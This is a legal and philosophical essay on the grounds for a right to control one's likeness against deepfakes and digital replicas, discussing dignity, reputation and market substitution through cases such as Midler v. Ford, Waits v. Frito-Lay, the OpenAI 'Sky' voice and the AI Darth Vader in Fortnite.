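Law professor Goodyear (2026) argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that most of the harm comes from what happens after a fake spreads. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in everyday life to actors on a stage. They present a "front" that fits what society expects and keep other behavior backstage. The front earns them "face", the good standing that others grant them in an encounter. A person in an embarrassing photograph at least chose to do what the camera recorded, but a replica takes away even that choice. Goodyear compares the replica's maker to a puppet master.

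He describes three harms that tend to follow one another. People lose control over how they appear, their standing suffers, and they may then feel ashamed and withdraw. One woman gave up writing out of shame over pornographic fakes of her. Nonsexual uses can also cause harm. A lawyer for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA reported that journalists among its members feared for their reputations if anyone put their likeness on a T-shirt or a doll.

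Goodyear uses "dignity" for all three harms. That fits the experience of someone in a pornographic fake, who may suffer them together and has no reason to separate them, but it makes his account less useful for the nurse, who has lost only control. He does say that the harm varies with the use and that sexual fakes often cause far more harm than false endorsements. He also thinks that a fake kept for private viewing does less harm to dignity, while Kirkpatrick thinks the central wrong has happened as soon as the fake exists.

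Goodyear would accept the now common description of the right of publicity as intellectual property, even though his aim is to protect dignity. A law known as Section 230 largely protects American internet platforms from suits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims, so platforms would have to take fakes down when people complain. He would also drop the requirement of a commercial use, which excludes most sexual fakes, and restore the concern for feelings that the right began with.

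### Public attitudes

*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace 2021) reports three surveys of what Americans think about deepfakes. The main one asked a representative sample of adults to judge deepfake videos made without the subject's consent. Kugler and Pace compared pornographic videos with non-pornographic ones, videos labeled as fictional with unlabeled ones, and videos of defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use, with more innocent scenes.

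Participants thought the pornographic videos were extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted to criminalize creating them. Labeling these videos as fictional did not make them seem any less wrong. The other videos seemed substantially less wrong when they were labeled or when they showed the person doing something that was not defamatory. In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

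Deception is a poor explanation for the result for pornography, because the perceived wrong remains even when a label removes the deception. The narrow dignity interest explains it easily. The result for nonpornographic deepfakes is harder for defenders of autonomy to explain. If people cared mainly about who decides how a likeness is used, a caption should not have mattered much, because it doesn't give the decision back. Kugler and Pace concluded that the law can probably deal with nonpornographic deepfakes only through defamation.

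But participants were judging videos of other people and may have felt differently about videos of themselves. "Substantially less wrongful" can also still mean somewhat wrong. *Face/Off*, a study of attitudes to using deepfakes to replace actors in films, adds a little support to the survey's findings. Few participants raised manipulation or personal attacks, and some worried instead that viewers who had each seen a different version of a film would have nothing to talk about. Most people don't seem to see a harmless replica as a grave wrong, though they may still think its maker should have asked.

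### Objections and replies

Nobody controls how other people see them. Friends gossip, cartoonists exaggerate and biographers reach unkind conclusions, and a right to prevent all this would be intolerable. Goffman's own account supports this objection, since he wrote that face is "only on loan" from society.

Defenders can reply that the claim is much narrower than a right to control other people's opinions. An enemy may tell everyone that A owes money and never pays, but may not sign A's checks. Cobb made a similar distinction in 1905, suggesting that a writer might sometimes be free to describe a person in words where printing a photograph would be wrong. Kirkpatrick allows drawings for a related reason. He argues that an artist interprets the subject, while software uses the subject's own features as material for making the subject perform.

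The labeled replica tests this reply. If the wrong is making someone appear to have done something, a clear caption leaves the nurse little to complain about, just as stamping "specimen" across a drawn check keeps it from being a forgery. If the wrong is using her features as raw material, the caption is irrelevant, but how the charity made the video matters. An animator who reached the same realism by hand, without feeding any photographs to a program, might escape the objection, although the nurse would see the same face saying the same words.

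It seems better to rest the claim on realism. People who watch a convincing replica of someone see her speaking, even when they know she did not. Goodyear cites research suggesting that viewers can form negative associations with someone from a fake they don't trust. A labeled and flattering replica still puts her on display, as Cobb would have said, but the wrong is small. That wrong supports a duty to ask her first and to stop if she refuses, but it would hardly support a prison sentence.

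Another objection is that dignity is a vague concept. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it "a useless concept", and one study that Goodyear cites found that Supreme Court justices had used the word in more than 900 opinions, with many different meanings. Some philosophers use it to mean the high rank that everyone shares, and others use it to mean self-control or respect. Goodyear replies that the definitions overlap enough to be useful. He describes dignity as protecting people's control over their standing against portrayals that break social norms and would shame them.

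Courts can decide cases without settling the philosophy by asking whether a reasonable person would find a use highly offensive, as Post and Rothman propose. Legislatures can name particular acts, such as making sexual images without consent. A more serious problem is that offensiveness depends on what a community finds shameful. A replica that shows a man kissing another man would count as degrading in some places and not in others, and a court that awarded damages for the shame might confirm the prejudice behind it. The autonomy interest is usually weaker than the dignity interest, but it is clearer here and avoids this problem because the court need only ask whether the man agreed to the portrayal.

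The last objection comes from performers who want to sell the use of their likeness. If a face is part of the person and not a product, it is hard to see how anyone could license it. Hughes noticed a version of this puzzle. If the law protects a thing because of its bond with the owner's personality, the owner's willingness to sell it suggests that the bond no longer exists.

Agreeing to a use of one's likeness is an exercise of autonomy. When Hanks let the makers of *Here* show him as a young man, he used the same power that the dental advertisement took from him. Cobb's account of waiver allows this, because someone who permits one use keeps the right to refuse the next. Handing over every future decision is different, because the person can no longer refuse. Rothman told Popp, in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, that nobody else should be able to own a living person's likeness or voice,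 even if that person wants the money. She worries about parents who sign away a young athlete's identity for what looks like a large sum at the time. Cobb's comparison with slavery was far too strong for one insurance advertisement, but it comes closer to describing a contract that lets a company make someone's replica say whatever the company likes for the rest of that person's life.

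## The case from reputation

A replica also gives other people false information about the person it copies. People judge someone by what they hear she said, did or endorsed. They discount gossip but have usually trusted recordings, because until recently recordings were hard to fake. A replica is a forgery of that kind of evidence. Kirkpatrick thought such a forgery wrong even if nobody ever sees it, but under the reputation rationale the harm occurs when somebody believes it.

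### Endorsement, association and good name

Suppose an unlabeled replica of a television chef known for vegetarian cooking recommends a frying pan in an advertisement, and viewers conclude that she vouches for it. This is false endorsement, and the best-fitting claim is under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. That section makes a business liable when its advertising would probably lead consumers to believe, wrongly, that someone sponsors or approves its goods.

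A sausage company might print her replica on its packets, with a line saying that she has nothing to do with the company. Shoppers may believe the line and still begin to think of sausages when they see her face, and a publisher of vegetarian cookbooks might pay her less as a result. She would then have lost goodwill, the favorable opinion that makes people want to hire her or buy from her. The right of publicity suits this harm because a claimant can sometimes win without showing that the use misled anyone. Post and Rothman's category of diminishment, which includes the portable toilets example, describes the same kind of loss.

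Suppose a fake "leaked" video shows her admitting that she serves meat stock to vegetarian diners. This damages her reputation, and she could sue for defamation. If the fake instead showed her sobbing over an invented illness, nobody would think worse of her, but she might have a false-light claim.

One fake can cause several of these harms. Post and Rothman note that a single wrongful act can injure several legal interests, and that each claim has its own requirements because it addresses a different harm. Courts have not always distinguished these harms, and the two best-known cases about imitated voices show how easily they can be confused.

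### Two singers who did not do commercials

In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, ran television commercials built on popular songs of the 1970s, which they hoped would remind young professionals of college. The agency wanted the original singers, but in ten cases it could not get them and used sound-alikes. Judge Noonan described one of these substitutions in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

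An advertising agency employee telephoned Bette Midler's manager, who learned that the job was a commercial and said, "We are not interested." The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" for Hedwig and told her to sound as much like it as possible. The agency had a license to use the song, and the commercial neither named nor showed Midler. But a number of people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her record, and many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

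The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against imitating a voice. Several possible claims did fail. Copyright does not cover a voice. California's publicity statute covers the use of a person's own voice, but the singer in the commercial was Hedwig. Midler could not claim unfair competition because she did not make television commercials and so did not compete with Ford's.

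Noonan relied instead on California's common-law right of publicity. In an earlier case, a cigarette company had shown the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car in a commercial. His face was not visible, but some viewers recognized the car's markings and inferred that he was driving it and endorsing the cigarettes. Noonan thought Hedwig's imitation had similarly given the impression that Midler was singing for Ford. He limited the ruling to advertisers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

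His reasoning mixes deception with ownership. He stressed the false impression, but he also wrote that to impersonate a singer's voice "is to pirate her identity", and he valued what Ford took at the price of hiring Midler to sing. Midler complained about what people would think of her. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Bette Midler owns her own voice* quotes her as saying, "They think I sold out." A jury awarded her $400,000 in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), but she received no punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating for the harm done.

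Three months after the *Midler* decision, another advertiser knowingly took the same risk. Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, had said in many interviews that musicians should not make commercials. The agency Tracy-Locke, working for Frito-Lay, modeled a radio advertisement for a new flavor of Doritos on Waits's "Step Right Up", a song that mocks advertising. It auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent more than ten years perfecting a Waits imitation. The musical director warned Carter that he might lose the job for sounding too much like Waits.

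Carter got the job. At the recording session, the executive producer, who had once offered Waits a Diet Coke commercial and been turned down immediately, asked Carter to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the result. The producer also recorded a safer version with another singer. On the day of release, a Tracy-Locke executive consulted a lawyer for ten minutes and described only the "feeling" of the music, without mentioning that the singer sounded like Waits. The executive told Frito-Lay about the legal risk, recommended Carter's version anyway and promised that the agency would cover any damages. More than 250 stations broadcast the commercial in the autumn of 1988. Waits first heard it while appearing on a Los Angeles radio program.

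The jury found for Waits on both claims, imitation of his voice under California law and false endorsement under the Lanham Act. In *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld almost all of the award.

| Award | Amount | Ruling on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of Waits's services | $100,000 | Affirmed |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 | Affirmed |
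| Injury to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value | $75,000 | Affirmed |
| Punitive damages | $2 million ($1.5 million from Tracy-Locke, $500,000 from Frito-Lay) | Affirmed |
| False endorsement under the Lanham Act | $100,000 | Canceled as a repeat of the market-value award |

The largest sum for actual harm was for hurt feelings, but those feelings were mostly about reputation. Waits testified that he spent days on the phone telling friends that the singer was not him. Rini and Cohen later described this kind of forced speech in connection with deepfakes. The judges also said that the commercial made him look like a hypocrite, and they cited this again to support the $75,000 for goodwill. An expert testified that Waits's fee for any future commercial would fall by $50,000 to $150,000. Cotter (2021), in *Damages for Noneconomic Harm in IP Law*, groups loss of reputation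 with emotional distress as noneconomic harm, but part of Waits's loss had a dollar value, even though he did not want to earn the fee.

The defendants argued that only a defamation suit could bring damages for lost reputation. The court disagreed and held that Waits could recover for any injury to his reputation caused by the misuse of his identity. Defamation would have been a poor fit, since singing for a snack company is not disgraceful. The ad embarrassed Waits because he had publicly criticized other musicians for doing commercials.

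The trial judge had told the jurors that reminding listeners of Waits was not enough, and that people who knew his voice must have believed he was singing. The appeals court observed that this added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* rule, but declined to decide whether the requirement was correct.

### The robot in the blond wig

Earlier in 1992, the same court had considered a case without evidence of confusion. A magazine advertisement for Samsung video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption read, "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad, after the show's hostess. White had not agreed to it or been paid, although the other celebrities in the series had.

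In the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992), Judge Goodwin, writing for the majority, agreed that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under California's statute. But he held that the common-law right of publicity protects identity, however an advertiser evokes it. He wrote that a rule listing nine forbidden methods would only prompt a clever advertiser to find a tenth. This part of his reasoning did not require anyone to be deceived. Post and Rothman summarize the case as allowing a claim over a robot that merely brought White to mind.

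White's false-endorsement claim required her to show that consumers were likely to be confused. She had no evidence of actual confusion, and Goodwin accepted that the figure was plainly a robot, but he still thought a jury should decide. In another advertisement in the series, the joke was that the talk-show host Morton Downey Jr. would run for president. Downey was paid for that advertisement, and readers might have assumed that White was paid for hers.

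Judge Alarcon dissented. He argued that the advertisements in the earlier cases gave their audiences reason to think the plaintiff had taken part, but that no reasonable person could mistake a metal robot for Vanna White or believe that she endorsed the recorder. In his view, the wig and gown were common among hostesses, the set belonged to the program, and the robot was only playing White's role, which an actor does not own. He warned that if reminding people of a performer were enough for liability, Gene Autry could have sued every other singing cowboy.

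Alarcon was right that nobody would think White was in the picture, but readers may still have thought she had agreed to the joke, as Downey had. The reputation rationale therefore supports sending the endorsement claim to a jury, but it does not support the publicity claim, which could succeed even if every reader knew that White had refused. That claim needs another basis, such as protecting the licensing income that concerned Judge Frank in *Haelan*. A jury awarded White $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*.

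### The trademark model

Dogan and Lemley (2006), in *What the Right of Publicity Can Learn from Trademark Law*, proposed rebuilding the right of publicity around the kind of harm missing from White's publicity claim. They argued that courts had described the right as property without justifying it, and so had no principled way to set its limits. Trademark law, by contrast, protects a brand name because shoppers rely on it to know who stands behind a product. Owners can stop uses that confuse shoppers and, if the mark is famous, some uses that weaken or tarnish it, but they cannot stop people from using the name to talk about the brand.

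Applied to people, this model would preserve the outcomes in *Midler* and *Waits*, because listeners in both cases believed that the singer was selling the product. White could win if readers probably thought she had approved the advertisement. A poster seller who does not suggest that the star approved the posters would probably not be liable. The protection against tarnishment gives the chef some grounds to object to the sausage packets, even if no shopper thinks she endorses them.

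One difficulty with the reputation argument is that confusion about endorsement depends partly on the law. Viewers assume that a star in a commercial consented because they know advertisers normally need permission. If the law let advertisers use stars freely, viewers would eventually stop assuming this, and the confusion that justified the claim would disappear. This is a milder form of Lemley's objection that the unjust enrichment argument comes close to a tautology. Defenders can reply that a star can be harmed while viewers still assume consent, and that viewers would lose a useful signal if they could no longer rely on that assumption.

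Performers have begun to use trademark law directly. In June 2026 the singer Lionel Richie applied to register short clips of his voice, including "Hello, is it me you're looking for?", as trademarks. Cole and Borchard (2026), in *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*, note that Taylor Swift and Matthew McConaughey have tried similar strategies. Applicants must show that the public takes the clip as a sign of who is behind a product, not just as a famous lyric. Even a successful registration might do little against a clone that sings something else.

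### OpenAI's "Sky" voice

The most prominent recent dispute over a sound-alike concerned OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In September 2023 OpenAI introduced five voices for it, and one of them, Sky, reminded many users of the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant that a lonely man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a more conversational version of the chatbot, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her".

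Johansson said in a public statement that Altman asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she declined. Two days before the demonstration, she said, he contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider. She wrote that the system's voice was so like hers that close friends and news organizations could not tell the difference. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain how it had made the voice, and the company stopped offering it.

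OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another professional actress and that it had never meant the voice to resemble Johansson's. The Washington Post reported that documents and recordings supported this account. OpenAI had hired the actress months before it approached Johansson, and the actress's agent said the company had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others were, but the software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer still.

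The evidence made it unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice or told the actress to imitate her. It could not show why OpenAI chose the actress from more than 400 submissions, because the company could have picked her voice for its resemblance to a film character's without telling her. No trial tested either side's account, and no one established how many users believed that Johansson had taken part.

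On these facts a *Midler* claim would have been hard to win, because Hedwig had been told to copy a record, whereas Sky's actress was apparently just speaking in her own voice. False endorsement depends less on intent. A voice that resembled Johansson's by accident could still mislead people if the company then encouraged the comparison, and Altman's post gave users a reason to make it. OpenAI could borrow Alarcon's argument and reply that the post referred to the role, a talking computer, rather than the actress who played it.

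The other actress also has a reputation and a career. She said through her agent that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. If resemblance alone were enough for a claim, a famous performer could stop an unknown one from selling her own voice. A rule against misleading the public avoids this problem. Under it, OpenAI could have kept using the actress's voice if it had said that Johansson was not involved and left *Her* out of its publicity.

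### Labels, flattery and private people

That remedy shows how easily a clear statement can cure this kind of wrong. If the Doritos commercial had opened with an announcement that Waits was not singing and did not approve, few listeners would have thought him a hypocrite. The wording matters, though, because an "AI-generated" label discloses how a video was made but not whether the person in it agreed. Hanks did license a replica for *Here*, so a viewer could reasonably think he had also licensed the one in a labeled dental plan ad. To prevent false endorsement, the advertiser would have to state that he did not agree, which few advertisers would want to do.

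Labels are less effective against unwelcome association, as with the sausage packets, and they disappear when people cut a clip and repost it. The reputation rationale also doesn't explain why participants in Kugler and Pace's survey thought a label made no difference to fake pornography.

A flattering fake seems harmless if a person's standing is all that matters. If the blood-donation charity had left the caption off its video of the retired nurse, her neighbors would probably have thought better of her. But a flattering portrayal can still hurt people whose friends know more about them than the audience does, as in Pavesich's case. Whether it does depends on what the person has said and done elsewhere, which the maker of a replica may not know. If the video doesn't conflict with what the nurse has said and done, she has little to complain about under this rationale.

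Rules made for celebrities do little for people without a public reputation. *Midler* protects only widely known voices. The *Waits* court interpreted this generously, so a singer need not be a superstar, but a schoolteacher would not qualify. A false-endorsement claim requires a commercial interest in one's identity, and advertisers gain little from the apparent approval of someone viewers don't recognize.

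Defamation law protects private people better. In January 2024 a recording spread that seemed to capture the principal of a high school near Baltimore making racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and went on leave. Police later concluded that the recording was fake and charged the school's athletic director. The principal had no fame to exploit, but the fake attacked his good name among parents, pupils and colleagues. A private person suing for defamation generally has to prove only that the publisher was careless, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The reputation rationale leaves private people without a claim mainly when a fake contains nothing discreditable about them.

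### When the person copied agrees

Deception also harms the buyers who trusted the chef's replica and now own a frying pan she never recommended. They cannot sue under the Lanham Act. The Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark* (2014) that the statute protects commercial interests and gives no claim to a consumer tricked into buying a disappointing product. *Lexmark* also displaced part of the *Waits* ruling on who may sue. The chef can still sue, and by protecting her own name she also protects her audience.

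This arrangement fails when the person copied has agreed to the deception. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent residents automated calls in which a clone of his voice spoke Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he does not speak. Adams told reporters that people stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. The calls did him no harm and may have helped him politically, but they misled listeners about their mayor.

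Rothman therefore separates the question of whether the person depicted authorized a fake from the question of whether it deceives the public into thinking it is authentic, which legislators often merge. She argues that much recent legislation gives too little weight to deception and sometimes encourages deceptive fakes. Tennessee's 2024 statute, for example, makes liability depend on authorization, whereas Washington State's rules on synthetic media in election campaigns apply only if a reasonable person would take the fake for real.

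Convincing fakes also make genuine recordings less useful as evidence. A politician caught on tape, for example, can now say that the tape is fake, an advantage that *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) calls the "liar's dividend". Each authorized fake that passes as real makes that excuse a little more believable. The copied person's consent does not resolve this objection, since Adams could agree to the calls for himself but not for the people who answered them.

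## The case from market substitution

A person can lose work to a replica even when it misleads nobody. Suppose a publisher clones an audiobook narrator's voice from her earlier recordings, uses the clone for its next fifty titles and prints "AI voice" on every cover. Listeners know what they are getting, and nothing in the books would embarrass her. She has still lost fifty jobs to a substitute that sounds like her and costs the publisher almost nothing for each extra book.

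Under the market-substitution rationale, a narrator is wronged when a clone of her voice takes her work. Narrators already compete with one another, but a human rival has to read the book and charges for the time. The clone offers publishers the voice that made them want this narrator, at a price she could never match. Her income falls first. Later, if singers and actors expect the same to happen to them, fewer will spend years learning to perform, and audiences will have less to enjoy. Rothman counts both effects among the possible harms of unauthorized replicas, and the Supreme Court relied on both in *Zacchini*.

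In *Digital Replicas*, an article prompted by the 2023 actors' strike, Curren makes the same case for screen actors. A studio with a replica has full control over the performance, and the replica needs no days off and no stunt double. Curren adds that actors differ from other workers whom machines replace, because a replica takes their face, voice, body and movements along with the job. This second point is about identity. It helps explain why losing a job to one's own copy feels worse than losing it to a robot, though the lost wages are the same.

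### Performers who don't deserve it

The substitution argument is easy to mistake for the labor argument because both usually end with a performer getting paid. The labor argument is based on the work that went into a performance, while the substitution argument is based on how unrestricted copying would affect performers' future incomes and the supply of performances.

A soap-opera actor who got his part through an uncle, never learns his lines properly and became popular by luck has a poor claim from desert. But if a replica takes over his role, he loses his salary, so his claim from substitution is as good as that of a hardworking colleague on the same pay. A great soprano who retired ten years ago has a strong claim from desert, because she earned whatever value her recordings have, but a poor claim from substitution, because a replica takes no work from her. It may take work from sopranos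 who are still singing, but they have no claim to her voice.

The income a performer loses to substitution is also a natural measure of what the copier owes her. The argument therefore tends to support a right to payment more than a veto. A narrator who receives her usual fee for each of the fifty books has no remaining complaint on this ground, even if she objects to the clone.

### Overexposure

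Copying can also wear out a person's appeal, much as fishing boats can empty a fishing ground that nobody owns. In *The Economic Structure of Intellectual Property Law* (2003), the economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner gave this as the main reason for protecting celebrities' names and faces. Like Madow, they doubted that the right of publicity makes many more people seek fame, but they worried that if nobody controlled a famous face, advertisers would exhaust its commercial value too soon. Mark Grady, a law professor, had made a similar argument in *A Positive Economic Theory of the Right of Publicity* (1994).

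Suppose that a single advertisement with a singer's face is worth $90,000 to the advertiser, and that each further advertisement lowers the value of all of them by $10,000 because the public is getting tired of her. Five advertisements are then worth $50,000 each, or $250,000 together. This is the highest possible total, so a singer who controlled her image would stop there. Without that control, a sixth advertiser could still gain $40,000 by using her image, but this would take $10,000 from each of the other five and reduce the total to $240,000. With nine advertisements, each is worth $10,000 and the total is $90,000.

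A performer's time used to limit how often she could appear in new work, and replicas remove that limit. In 2023 an AI-generated song called "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and became a hit with people who thought it was a real release. One such song may not harm a singer, but hundreds every month might leave listeners with little interest in the next real album.

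The example assumes that exposure lowers value. Exposure is more likely to raise an unknown singer's value, and even a star may gain from being everywhere for a while. Boring an audience also differs from emptying a sea, because a public bored with one face can turn to another. And the argument supports giving somebody control without showing that it should be the person whose face is copied. A record company that owned the singer's replica would have the same reason to ration it, so Landes and Posner's argument gives her no protection against the company.

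### Counting the lost work

The best figures so far are for voice actors. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American advocacy group, surveyed the trade in early 2025 and again a year later. *The State of Voiceover* (NAVA, 2025) collected 1,305 responses in about two weeks, and the 2026 edition collected 1,379 in a month. In the 2025 survey, nearly 15 percent of voice actors said they had lost work to synthetic voices.

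It is less clear whether that share has since grown. Enterprise DNA's *Voice Actors Head to DC as AI Job Losses Hit 21 Percent* (2026), a business site's account of a NAVA announcement that May, put the new figure at 21 percent, up from 14 percent a year earlier. But a few weeks later, the headline of a NAVA release, *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), repeated the old figure. NAVA may have reused an old line. If respondents had been a random sample, a seven-point rise would be far too large to be due to chance.

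The respondents were not a random sample. NAVA found them through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list of about 4,000 people. Someone who has just lost a client to a synthetic voice has more reason than most to respond. But people who have left the trade probably don't read its Facebook groups, so the surveys could miss some of the worst losses. The percentages also give equal weight to everyone who reported losing work, whether they lost one short advertisement or half a year's income.

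The biggest difficulty for the argument about replicas is that a "synthetic voice" need not be a copy of the person who lost the job. A company that switches to a stock voice bought from a software firm causes the same loss of income as one that uses a replica, without copying the actor. The 2026 questionnaire asked how people had found out. One possible answer was that the client had told them a synthetic voice would replace them because it was faster and cheaper. Another was that a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, which leaves the voice actor to guess the reason. Only the third, hearing a synthetic version of one's own voice "in the wild", clearly describes a replica.

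Many voice actors are open to the technology. According to NAVA, three in five respondents to the 2025 survey would consider letting someone make an artificial copy of their voice if the arrangement were ethical. Comments in the 2026 survey included an expectation of good pay for such a copy and a hope that AI could give voices to people with disabilities.

The evidence is much weaker for screen actors. Los Angeles has lost a great deal of film work, and production jobs fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. But the fall began before the current tools existed and spans the long strikes of 2023, so it is weak evidence of how much damage AI did. Curren's warning that replicas could make acting careers obsolete is a forecast, and so are most claims about dubbing actors, fashion models and background actors. Background actors look especially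 exposed, because nobody buys a ticket to see a particular face in a crowd and one scan could fill many scenes. These are reasons to expect losses, but they don't show how many there have been.

### Whether listeners accept the copy

A voice clone can replace a particular audiobook narrator only if it sounds like her to buyers. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that participants took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 percent of the time.

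Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger test and got a lower figure. They collected recordings of 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts and cloned the voices with a commercial text-to-speech system. Each of 1,290 listeners heard a real recording followed by another clip and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When the second clip was a clone of the first speaker, listeners said yes 59 percent of the time, only ten points below the 69 percent for another genuine recording of that speaker. They said yes 26 percent of the time when it was a real recording of somebody else of the same sex and of similar age and accent. In most trials the listeners did not recognize the speaker, and fans of a narrator might be harder to satisfy.

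People are also bad at telling whether a voice is human. Participants in the study by Barrington and colleagues correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60 percent of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI* (2026) used 16 clips from simulated scam calls, some human and some artificial, and found that average accuracy was worse than guessing. Listeners relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, which current software can imitate. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge voice clones to be more human than real voices, as other researchers had found with artificial faces, and found that they did not. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from studies like these that people cannot reliably detect AI-generated voices unaided.

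These tests matter more for fraud than for lost work because they measured what people hear, not what they buy. A criminal has to fool the listener, but a publisher can sell an audiobook openly labeled "AI voice" if listeners find it good enough. Some people who can hear the difference will buy the cheaper audiobook anyway, and some who can't will refuse it once they read the label. The tests show that a clone could replace a narrator, which makes the forecasts of lost jobs more credible but doesn't document any further losses.

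### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025 the online game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader whom players could talk to. The character spoke in an AI copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films and had died the year before. According to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Jones had agreed to this kind of use in a deal that let the voice-cloning company Respeecher use his archived recordings. His family publicly supported the Fortnite character.

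The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite's owner, Epic Games, with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices dealings between employers and unions. AP's *Actors charge “unfair” use of AI for Darth Vader’s voice in Fortnite* reports that the union accused the company of using AI-generated voices to replace union members' work without giving notice or a chance to bargain. Employers with a union generally cannot make such changes to working conditions on their own.

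In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA avoided questioning the deal with Jones. It celebrated the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas and welcomed technology that lets new generations enjoy famous roles. Its complaint concerned the members who had previously done the work of matching Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games.

The arguments from identity could not have helped these actors. Jones had consented, so nobody had overridden his autonomy. Few players can have believed that Jones, who had died in 2024, was answering them live. The actors who lost the work could not complain that the software had copied them, because their job had been to sound like Jones, just as Ula Hedwig's had been to sound like Bette Midler for Ford. If anyone had a claim to that voice, it was Jones.

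Their loss was still real, and only market substitution explains why it might matter. Market substitution also helps explain why the union turned to labor law. A right over one's likeness lets a person refuse, and Jones had consented. Labor law gave the union a right to hear about the change beforehand and negotiate over it on behalf of everyone it affected. The union's statement did not ask Epic to remove the character.

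The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. In July 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), 95 percent of voting members approved a new video game contract, ending a strike that had lasted nearly a year. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by the end of that month, but it relied on a handful of posts on X that neither side had confirmed. The timing makes the report plausible, since the new contract included rules on consent and disclosure for AI. In April 2026 Epic unveiled a feature that builds on the Vader technology and lets people who design Fortnite worlds add AI characters that hold conversations.

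### Tilly Norwood and honest competition

An invented voice would have taken just as much work from the Vader imitators as a copy of Jones's voice. The same is true of faces. Tilly Norwood, whose makers said in 2025 that they hoped it would become the next Scarlett Johansson, is a synthetic performer, not a replica of anyone. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, said of digital replicas and synthetic performers in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". On this account, the important difference is that a replica is based on a union performer who can refuse and must be paid.

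Synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood pose a problem for anyone who bases the right to control a likeness on market substitution. If the wrong is taking work from actors, a film that casts Tilly wrongs them as much as a film that uses an unauthorized replica of a real actress. It arguably does more harm, since a producer with a synthetic performer never has to pay anyone for a face. Yet no particular actress can show that the part would have been hers. Critics have alleged that Tilly's makers trained it on the performances of real people. If so, those people may have a claim, but it would depend on the copying and would exist even if Tilly never got a job.

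We can still only forecast how much work synthetic performers will take from human actors. In a survey by the National Research Group and TheWrap, 56 percent of respondents said AI actors would never be as good as humans, and 7 percent said they already were. People are not very reliable at predicting their own tastes, and a producer may accept a worse performance that costs much less. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement with the studios already limits their use of synthetic performers.

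Rothman thinks the law should mostly not try to prevent such losses. In Rothman's view, a replica is "presumptively benign" if the person copied has agreed and the audience knows what it is watching, even if it disrupts the market. Actors already accept fewer jobs because of reality television, animation and sports broadcasts, and Rothman expects them to tolerate some computer-generated performances as well. Rothman would let unions bargain for rules that favor human actors but would not have the law impose them.

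Economists have another reason to agree. When a new bakery opens and the old one has to cut its prices, the old baker's loss is the customers' gain, and nobody concludes that the new baker did anything wrong. An argument based only on effects has to count such gains. Cheap synthetic narration lets publishers record books that would never have justified a narrator's fee, and it lets people with dyslexia listen to texts they would struggle to read. Narrators' losses may be larger than these gains, but anyone who makes the argument has to show that.

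The performers' strongest answer is about incentives. Unlike a new bakery, which doesn't need the old one to exist, a voice clone depends on somebody having learned to read aloud well. If cloning makes that training unprofitable, audiences as well as performers may end up worse off. This seems a good reason to stop people from cloning a narrator without paying her. It is a weaker reason to stop synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, unless they also need a steady supply of new human performances to imitate. Perhaps they do, but nobody has yet measured how much.

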